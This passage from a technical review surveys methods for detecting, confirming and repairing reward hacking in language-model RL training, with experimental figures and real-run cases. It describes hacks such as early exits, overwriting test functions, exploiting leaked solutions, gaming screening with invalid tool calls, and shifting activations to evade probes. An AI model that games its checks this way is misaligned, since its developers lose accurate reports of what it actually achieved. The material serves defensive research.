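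TRACE also works only when the model writes reasoning that can be cut short. One of the programming models stopped writing any, so the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison. TRACE would also miss an early exit that the model didn't explain first, though the missing reasoning would be easy to notice.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also used the scores to search for unknown flaws. They divided responses into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model correctly pointed to the leaked answers. But this was an easy test, because the published prompt already said that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. The search also depends on having both kinds of response.

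### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look at how the model's parameters would have to change to make a response more likely. They expect hacked and honest responses to call for different changes even when the texts look alike. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

1. It selects the five layers of the network that change the model's internal representation of the text the most.
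2. It adds a small set of trainable parameters to those layers and calculates the gradient of each response's log-probability with respect to them.
3. It compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers and scales it to a standard length. The result is the response's fingerprint.
4. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and a reviewer reads the 16 most typical responses in each to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

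In the experiments, the reviewer was a strong language model. On logic questions, GRIFT reached an F1 score of around 80%, compared with about 60% for TRACE and 40% for an AI monitor. On programming problems with leaked solutions, the scores were around 80%, 60% and 10%.

GRIFT needs a mix of hacked and honest responses. The table shows F1 scores on mathematics problems with leaked answers for GRIFT and for two methods that use the model's internal representations instead of gradients.

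| Training step | GRIFT | Internal representations, two clusters | Internal representations, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

By step 20, 92% of the responses were hacks. Wang, Pham and colleagues explain that the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks between both clusters. The trained classifier's accuracy was mediocre throughout but did not collapse, because it had learned from labelled examples to tell hacks from other responses.

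When the hack share is 1, there is also a problem with the labelling rule: both clusters contain only hacks, but the rule still marks one of them as honest. It picks the cluster in which the reviewer considers more of the typical responses honest. A careful reviewer might notice that all 32 responses are hacks, but the AI reviewer tended to be too generous. At step 20, it judged 31% of the typical responses in the hacked cluster honest, whereas a test with altered hints found that only 4.5% of the cluster's responses were honest.

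Adding honest responses from an earlier checkpoint might restore the contrast, if the program calculates all the fingerprints with the same model. The published experiments cluster each checkpoint's responses separately. Wang, Pham and colleagues consider late detection less useful because a developer would want to intervene earlier. They intervened at step 10 of the mathematics run by fine-tuning that checkpoint on responses that GRIFT had classified as honest. This raised true accuracy from 30.5% to 37.1%, whereas continuing the flawed training reduced it to 5.7%.

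### A direction for shortcuts

A language model's *activations* are the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. Some concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, and projecting a response's activations onto that direction measures how strongly the response involves the concept. Wu and Tang (2026) used this technique in *From Rebound to Remedy* on two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2. The models were learning to solve programming problems and could also rewrite the function that tests their code.

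The hack developed in three phases. For about the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests but failed, because they inserted new test cases that their own programs could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. They then rewrote the tests again, replacing them with print statements that always pass. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model.

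Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they earned from honest work. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and did not return to hacking, but the weaker Llama model did. Limiting the number of correct rollouts that counted in each update made both models return to hacking sooner.

This pattern complicates comparing checkpoints because the first steps of the run already contain hacking. A developer who counts rewritten tests would find many at the start and might conclude that little has changed by the end. Counting only the rewritten tests that earned the reward would avoid this mistake.

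To find the direction for shortcuts, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes raising a score by closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other describes fixing the problem. For 60 pairs, they recorded the activations at the end of each sentence, in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network. The direction d is the average difference:

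d = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the shortcut and honest sentences in pair i. The direction d ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly. A rollout with activations h gets the shortcut score h · d.

Training barely changed the direction. When Wu and Tang recalculated it from models trained with and without access to the tests, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99 (1 means identical). During training, the average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate, but it stayed level in the runs without access. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen rollout without a hack 97% of the time. For directions representing wordiness, formality and code style, the figure was 51% to 57%, where 50% is chance. Directions for deception and for awareness of being tested tracked the hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did.

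The 97% figure requires both hacked and honest rollouts, so it can't be calculated for a batch in which every rollout hacks. A developer can still compare that batch's average score with the starting model's. The experiment covers nearly uniform hacking, since Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time on the test problems after training. It doesn't cover a policy that honestly passes almost everything, since even the version trained without access solved only 15.2% of the test problems. The shortcut score of such a policy is therefore unknown, and its average could change even if the direction stays stable.

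Wu and Tang also turned the score into a training penalty, *Advantage Modification*. They compare each rollout's shortcut score with the others in its group and express the difference in standard deviations, z. If z is positive, the more effective version of the method changes the reward r to

r′ = r · (1 − α / (1 + e⁻ᶻ))

and otherwise leaves it alone. A successful hack earns 3.5. With α = 2 and z = 1, its reward becomes −1.6. With α = 1, it would still earn 0.9, more than the 0.5 for a program that runs but fails the tests. This may explain why the hacking rate of Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when the researchers raised α from 1 to 2. (The paper describes the activations used here as coming from the last token of the prompt. Those would be the same for every rollout in a group, so the method can work only if they come from the response.)

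This penalty cannot remove a hack that every rollout in the group uses, because z is relative to the group. If all 16 rollouts rewrite the tests, those with above-average shortcut scores lose their reward and the rest keep 3.5. Training then favours hacks that look less like shortcuts. More generally, a detector can lose accuracy once training penalizes what it detects.

### Classifiers and features

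A classifier trained in advance doesn't depend on a mixed batch. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their activations. For a new response, the classifier estimates the probability of hacking at every token and averages the estimates over tokens and layers. The response counts as a hack if the average is 0.5 or more.

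On the version trained entirely on hacks, the F1 scores for the three models were 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96, measured against GPT-4o's judgements. On versions trained on mixtures that were not used to train the classifier, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. A hack share of 1 therefore does not by itself prevent detection. But the classifier has to be trained on examples of hacks, and a new exploit may not resemble them. Wilhelm and colleagues also produced the hacking by fine-tuning on examples, so their results do not show how well the method works on hacks that a policy discovers during reinforcement learning.

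Another option is to count many features of the activations without deciding in advance which ones indicate a hack. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The agents received a reward of 0.02 for each message they sent in certain phases of a game. A feature for duplicate messages became more frequent late in training, as did one for duplicate diary entries, which brought no reward. A plain text search confirmed both trends. Such counts can reveal a habit that the whole policy has adopted, because they are compared with counts from earlier steps of the same run.

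### What to save while a run is still healthy

Most of these comparisons need material from before the hack spread. Another run's log is a poor guide to when a hack began, since Deng and colleagues found that even runs with identical settings started hacking at different times.

| Method | What it compares with | Usable at a hack share of 1? | What to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent | Earlier rollouts | Yes, if some predate the hack | Full responses from the whole run |
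| TRACE | The starting model's average score | Yes, if responses contain reasoning | The starting model and a set of problems without known flaws |
| Gradient fingerprints | Other responses from the same checkpoint | No | Honest responses to add to the clusters, an untested repair |
| Average shortcut score | The starting model's average score | Yes, if the exploit resembles a shortcut | The starting model |
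| Advantage Modification | Other rollouts in the group | No | Saved material does not help, because the penalty is relative to the group |
| Trained activation classifier | Labelled hacks and honest responses | Yes, for similar hacks | Labelled examples of both |
| Feature counts | Earlier steps | Yes, if a feature captures the habit | Responses, and a checkpoint with which to recompute activations |

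## Confirming a suspected uniform hack and repairing the run

Suppose a training run on calendar problems has an average reward of 0.99 and a variance of 0.01. Each step has 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and all 16 rollouts pass for about 85% of the prompts. These numbers could come from a policy that has mastered the task, one that exits early on every problem, or one whose responses no longer depend on the prompt. A few quick checks can usually tell them apart. Repairing the policy is harder, because fixing the verifier can leave training with no gradient.

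### Three runs with the same reward

The three runs below are invented for illustration. Each trains on four kinds of problem: merging bookings, listing free hours, counting clashes and finding the busiest day. In run A, the policy has learned to solve all four. In run B, nearly every program the policy writes exits early. In run C, a fault in the data loader has left only merging problems in recent batches, and the policy now writes the same merging function whatever the prompt asks for. That function is correct for the only problems the policy still sees.

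*RAGEN-2* (2026) uses the term *template collapse* for a condition like run C's, in which the model's reasoning stops depending on the input. It links the collapse to low reward variance, which lets regularization terms outweigh the gradient from the task. A run whose reward saturated without a hack could therefore collapse into a template later.

| Check | Run A: honest mastery | Run B: uniform hack | Run C: one template |
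|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward and variance | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Ten responses | Programs that suit their prompts | Early exits | Correct, nearly identical programs |
| Share of groups in which every rollout fails | Fell from 40% to 0 over 300 steps | Fell from 40% to 0 over 20 steps | Fell to 0 when the prompts changed |
| Held-out score on training rollouts | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
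| Held-out score on 300 fixed prompts, early checkpoint and now | 0.30, then 0.90 | 0.30, then 0.00 | 0.30, then 0.25 |
| Training rollouts rescored with a patched verifier | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

The easiest check is to read ten responses, each to a different prompt, alongside their prompts. Ten are enough to catch an obvious uniform hack, as the earlier audit arithmetic showed. Run B fails this check immediately, but run C may pass because each program is correct for its prompt.

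The next check is to count all-pass and all-fail groups, including any that dynamic sampling discarded. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO and found that performance was lower where more problems had only failing rollouts (correlation −0.86). A hack breaks this link because it removes all-fail groups without solving the problems. If the hardest prompts go from all-fail to all-pass within 20 steps, their responses are the ones to read first. But the count alone doesn't justify stopping a run. *What Broke & Why* describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, where 70% of steps had zero reward and zero loss. The developer nearly ended the run, but the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

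The held-out verifier separates run B from the other two, but someone still has to read the responses for which the two verifiers give different results. In one run in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, many of these differences came from programs that contained no hack but had bugs the exploitable verifier missed.

Scoring an early checkpoint on the same fixed prompts reveals the problem in run C. The run's score has fallen slightly since that checkpoint, and it now passes only on merging problems. A retrieval test from *RAGEN-2* can confirm the diagnosis. For each response, the developer calculates how likely the model would be to write it after each of 64 different prompts, then guesses that it came from the prompt that makes it most likely. If the responses don't depend on their prompts, the guesses are right 1.56% of the time, which is chance. Runs B and C would both score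 near chance on varied prompts, so this test can supplement the held-out verifier but not replace it. Repairing run C requires fixing the data loader and restoring the missing problems, but the verifier can stay the same.

### Closing the loophole and rescoring old rollouts

In run B, the developer has to fix the verifier without creating another fault. Rejecting programs that contain `sys.exit` would still let through `os._exit(0)`, which ends the process the same way. A better patch runs the submitted program in one process and checks its output in another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar separation, where a fresh environment grades the model's code so that changes to the original environment cannot affect the verifier.

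*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) accepts a patch only if it preserves the task's specification, makes the recorded exploit fail, and still lets a reference solution or another legitimate solution pass. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) adds a fresh attempt by a solver that sees only the original instructions, to check that a legitimate solution can still be found. These tests also help confirm a suspected hack. If every stored rollout scores 0 after the patch, either the policy was hacking or the new verifier rejects everything, and running known correct programs through the verifier shows which.

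Rescoring rollouts from the whole run also shows when the hack began to spread. The old and new scores agree until then, so checkpoints from before the scores diverge are still usable. Rescoring requires the full responses, not just the logged rewards, and for agents that edit files it also requires a copy of the starting environment.

### Why a patch may not repair the policy

The patched verifier gives every early exit a reward of 0. If all 16 rollouts in a group exit early, their rewards are equal again, so group-based algorithms give every rollout an advantage of zero. Replacing the 0 with a penalty of −1 leaves the advantages at zero, because the group baseline subtracts the penalty.

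Recovery therefore depends on how often the policy still solves a problem without the hack. The earlier formula for uniform groups also gives the share of groups that contain both successes and failures.

| Honest success per rollout | Groups of 16 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
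| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% |

In run B, the honest success rate is 0.1%, so only about one of the 64 groups in each step carries a signal. The number is lower if the few successes cluster on easy prompts.

The earlier formula for a hack that works on a share u of prompts leads to the same conclusion. With plain advantages, the push on the hack is proportional to u − V, where V is the pass rate. Before the patch, u and V are both about 1, so the push is close to zero. After the patch, u is 0 and V is 0.001, so u − V is −0.001. If the developer had patched the verifier while 30% of rollouts still solved their problems, u − V would have been −0.3, and the push against the hack would have been 300 times as strong.

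The working program is now rare, rewarded and slow to spread, as the exploit was at the start of the run. It also lacks the exploit's advantage of working on every problem.

Some algorithms keep a training signal for longer, but DAPO's dynamic sampling would need about 32,000 prompts and half a million rollouts to fill a batch of 512 prompts with mixed groups. A PPO critic that has learned to predict a reward of 1 would initially give every early exit an advantage of about −1. This signal fades as the critic learns to predict the lower reward, and it discourages exiting without specifically encouraging working code.

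A patched run can look like one that was never viable. *What Broke & Why* reports a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model. The book recommends deciding before launch when to stop a run that produces no mixed groups, and the same rule makes sense after a patch.

### Returning to a checkpoint or training on honest solutions

Returning to a checkpoint from before the onset restores the honest attempts that group-based training needs. If the policy solved 30% of problems at that point, nearly every group gives a training signal. A few early exits at the chosen checkpoint do little harm if the patch works, because they no longer receive any reward. The halfway step recorded by Deng and colleagues would be too late to return to, since half of the rollouts were hacks by then. Rolling back discards the training done since the checkpoint, including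 any honest skills learned alongside the hack.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, although its repeated runs restarted from the beginning and left the loophole open. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on outputs from three runs that had learned to overwrite their tests. They then repeated the runs with the same random seeds, penalizing rollouts that the probe flagged. Hacking did not break out in any of them. The probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, but the policy's activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hacked run can therefore supply training data for a good monitor, though the monitor may become less reliable in a run that develops differently.

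If no suitable checkpoint exists, supervised training can teach the policy to write working programs again. It raises the probability of every token in a given solution, so it does not depend on differences in reward. Rescored rollouts from early in the run can provide the solutions. In one ordinary warm-up in *What Broke & Why*, 313 steps on a few hundred worked solutions raised next-token accuracy from 75.4% to 93.3%. According to the book, a model can predict the next token of a given solution well and still fail to write one itself, so the developer should test complete responses before resuming reinforcement learning.

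Any hack left among the examples might lead some models to use other kinds. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. Without being asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. In the gradient-fingerprint experiments, fine-tuning on filtered responses raised true accuracy early in a hacked mathematics run, at step 10. That policy still produced many honest responses, so the result doesn't show that the method can repair a uniformly hacked one.

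### Easier prompts and a stronger pull toward the reference model

Adding easier prompts can restore mixed groups without changing the algorithm. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found one, so Dr. GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Three other methods, which give credit for intermediate steps or encourage varied attempts, also failed. When half of the training problems had only five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned to solve the large graphs too.

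The choice of easy problems mattered. From graphs with two long branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then guess, and it could solve graphs with five very short branches by looking up a single connection. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

Unlike these models, which lacked a skill, a hacked policy may have the skill and not use it. If the policy exits early on easy prompts as often as on hard ones, adding easy prompts produces more groups whose rewards are all zero. A developer can check for this by sampling a few hundred responses to the proposed prompts before training on them.

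The evidence that easier problems prevent hacking is more direct. In the test-overwriting experiments, all ten unmonitored runs hacked on problems that the starting model solved 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, six of ten runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later.

A KL penalty, which still acts when all advantages are zero, offers another way back now that exits earn nothing. The pull is weak at common settings, however. Consider a policy with only two responses, which writes a working program 0.1% of the time and otherwise exits early. Suppose the reference model prefers the working program by three to one, as in the earlier calendar example. If β is the weight of the penalty and L(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), then

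average KL pull ÷ average reward push = β · [L(0.75) − L(0.001)] ≈ 8β

With a weight of 0.001, the penalty adds less than 1% to the already tiny push from the reward. At 0.1 it adds about 80%, but a weight that large also holds back new learning. Prakash and Buvanesh found that one of their failed methods became more stable when the weight started at 0.1 and declined to 0.001, but the method still solved no large graphs. Reloading a checkpoint undoes the change faster.

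### Penalties, screening and inoculation prompting

When a monitor identifies hacks during training, the program can penalize them or remove them from the update, and removing them is called *screening*. Neither method gives the update a useful direction when every rollout in a group is a hack, because a penalty shifts all the rewards equally and screening leaves nothing to train on. Projected audit correction has a similar weakness. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* points out that removing hacked rollouts can leave hard prompts without reward variance even earlier, because hacks take over first where valid solutions are scarce. These methods are better suited to protecting a restarted run than to recovering a uniformly hacked one.

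The most detailed measurements come from the test-overwriting project, which trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO. According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution, but the model could replace it by defining its own. In the project's first round, with three runs per setting, the untrained model tried this in only 0.09% of responses. Hacking rose sharply after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, the model hacked 79% of test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the function anyway.

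With exact labels, a penalty kept the final hacking rate near zero, and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both versions also wrote correct code more often than a model trained without the loophole. With labels that were wrong 10% of the time, the penalty left an average hacking rate of 15%, because one of the three runs learned to hack despite the penalty.

The arithmetic of the reward helps explain that failure. A correct solution earned 3.0, valid formatting earned another 0.5, and the penalty was 3.0. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns on average

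0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that fails normally earns 0.5, so training still favours the hack over an honest failure. If the monitor also wrongly penalizes 10% of honest attempts, a policy that solves a share s of problems earns an average of 0.2 + 3s from honest attempts. Honest attempts earn more than the hack only when s is above 20%, which was roughly the starting model's success rate. A larger penalty would lower this threshold but also penalize wrongly flagged honest attempts more heavily.

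In the first round of experiments, a probe-based penalty eliminated hacking even though the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. In the later experiments, which used ten seeds per setting, most runs still hacked when the researchers penalized rollouts flagged by an ordinary probe or AI judge. One likely reason is that the first probe had learned from examples of this kind of test tampering, while the ordinary probe in the later experiments had learned from other tasks. The later probe built from hacked runs worked well, which supports this explanation.

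Simulated monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real ones of similar accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the policy to exploit. With a real judge, hacked programs increasingly came with explanations and printed test results. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but when the penalty rose with the probe's or judge's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40% of runs ended up producing almost entirely wrong answers.

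In *inoculation prompting*, the developer trains the model with a system prompt that encourages or permits the exploit, then removes the prompt after training. The aim is for the model to associate hacking with the instruction and behave honestly without it. In the first round, this gave modest and very inconsistent protection. Some runs hacked almost as much without the prompt as unprotected runs did, and the most protective prompt also reduced programming performance the most. An inoculated policy is expected to hack during training, so its reward curve can saturate like that of any other hacked run.

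### Repairs in real training runs

Published accounts of real runs mostly describe changes to the reward, the environment or the data. It is hard to find a documented case of a developer returning to an earlier checkpoint after a hack had spread.

Screening caused one exploit in a commercial product, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the model on interactions with users. The training program originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of training. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The model also avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Through monitoring, the developers noticed a steep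 fall in the share of responses with edits, and they stabilized it by changing the reward.

In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model training on programming tasks found copies of the reference solutions in places such as build folders and package caches. On one group of tasks, the hack appeared in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of the rewarded ones. It was far from uniform, but it already accounted for much of what training reinforced. The developers removed the leaked solutions and protected the test files from tampering. They also repaired a separate reward collapse, caused partly by an AI judge that was too lenient about invalid tool use. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270.

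A wrong diagnosis delayed the repair of a search agent in *What Broke & Why*. The agent's reward added points for good search behaviour to points for correct answers. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302 as responses hit the length limit. The developer doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. The successful repair multiplied the behaviour points by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises with correctness. According to the book, this factor can be zero almost everywhere on very hard tasks, which again leaves groups without a signal.

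A repair also needs continued checking. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that a one-time correction stops working as further training moves the policy toward the verifier's remaining errors. Wu and Tang's models abandoned one way of rewriting tests and later found another, so a period without detected hacks can be misleading. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular audits throughout training and a grader that sets the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before the program calculates the group's advantages. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% in both of its models, though that figure leaves out any exploits the grader missed.

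Resetting the policy is not enough if its outputs have already entered other training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward tended to favour responses mentioning goblins or gremlins. The habit spread to responses without the personality prompt, and many examples of it turned up in the supervised training data for a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress the habit.
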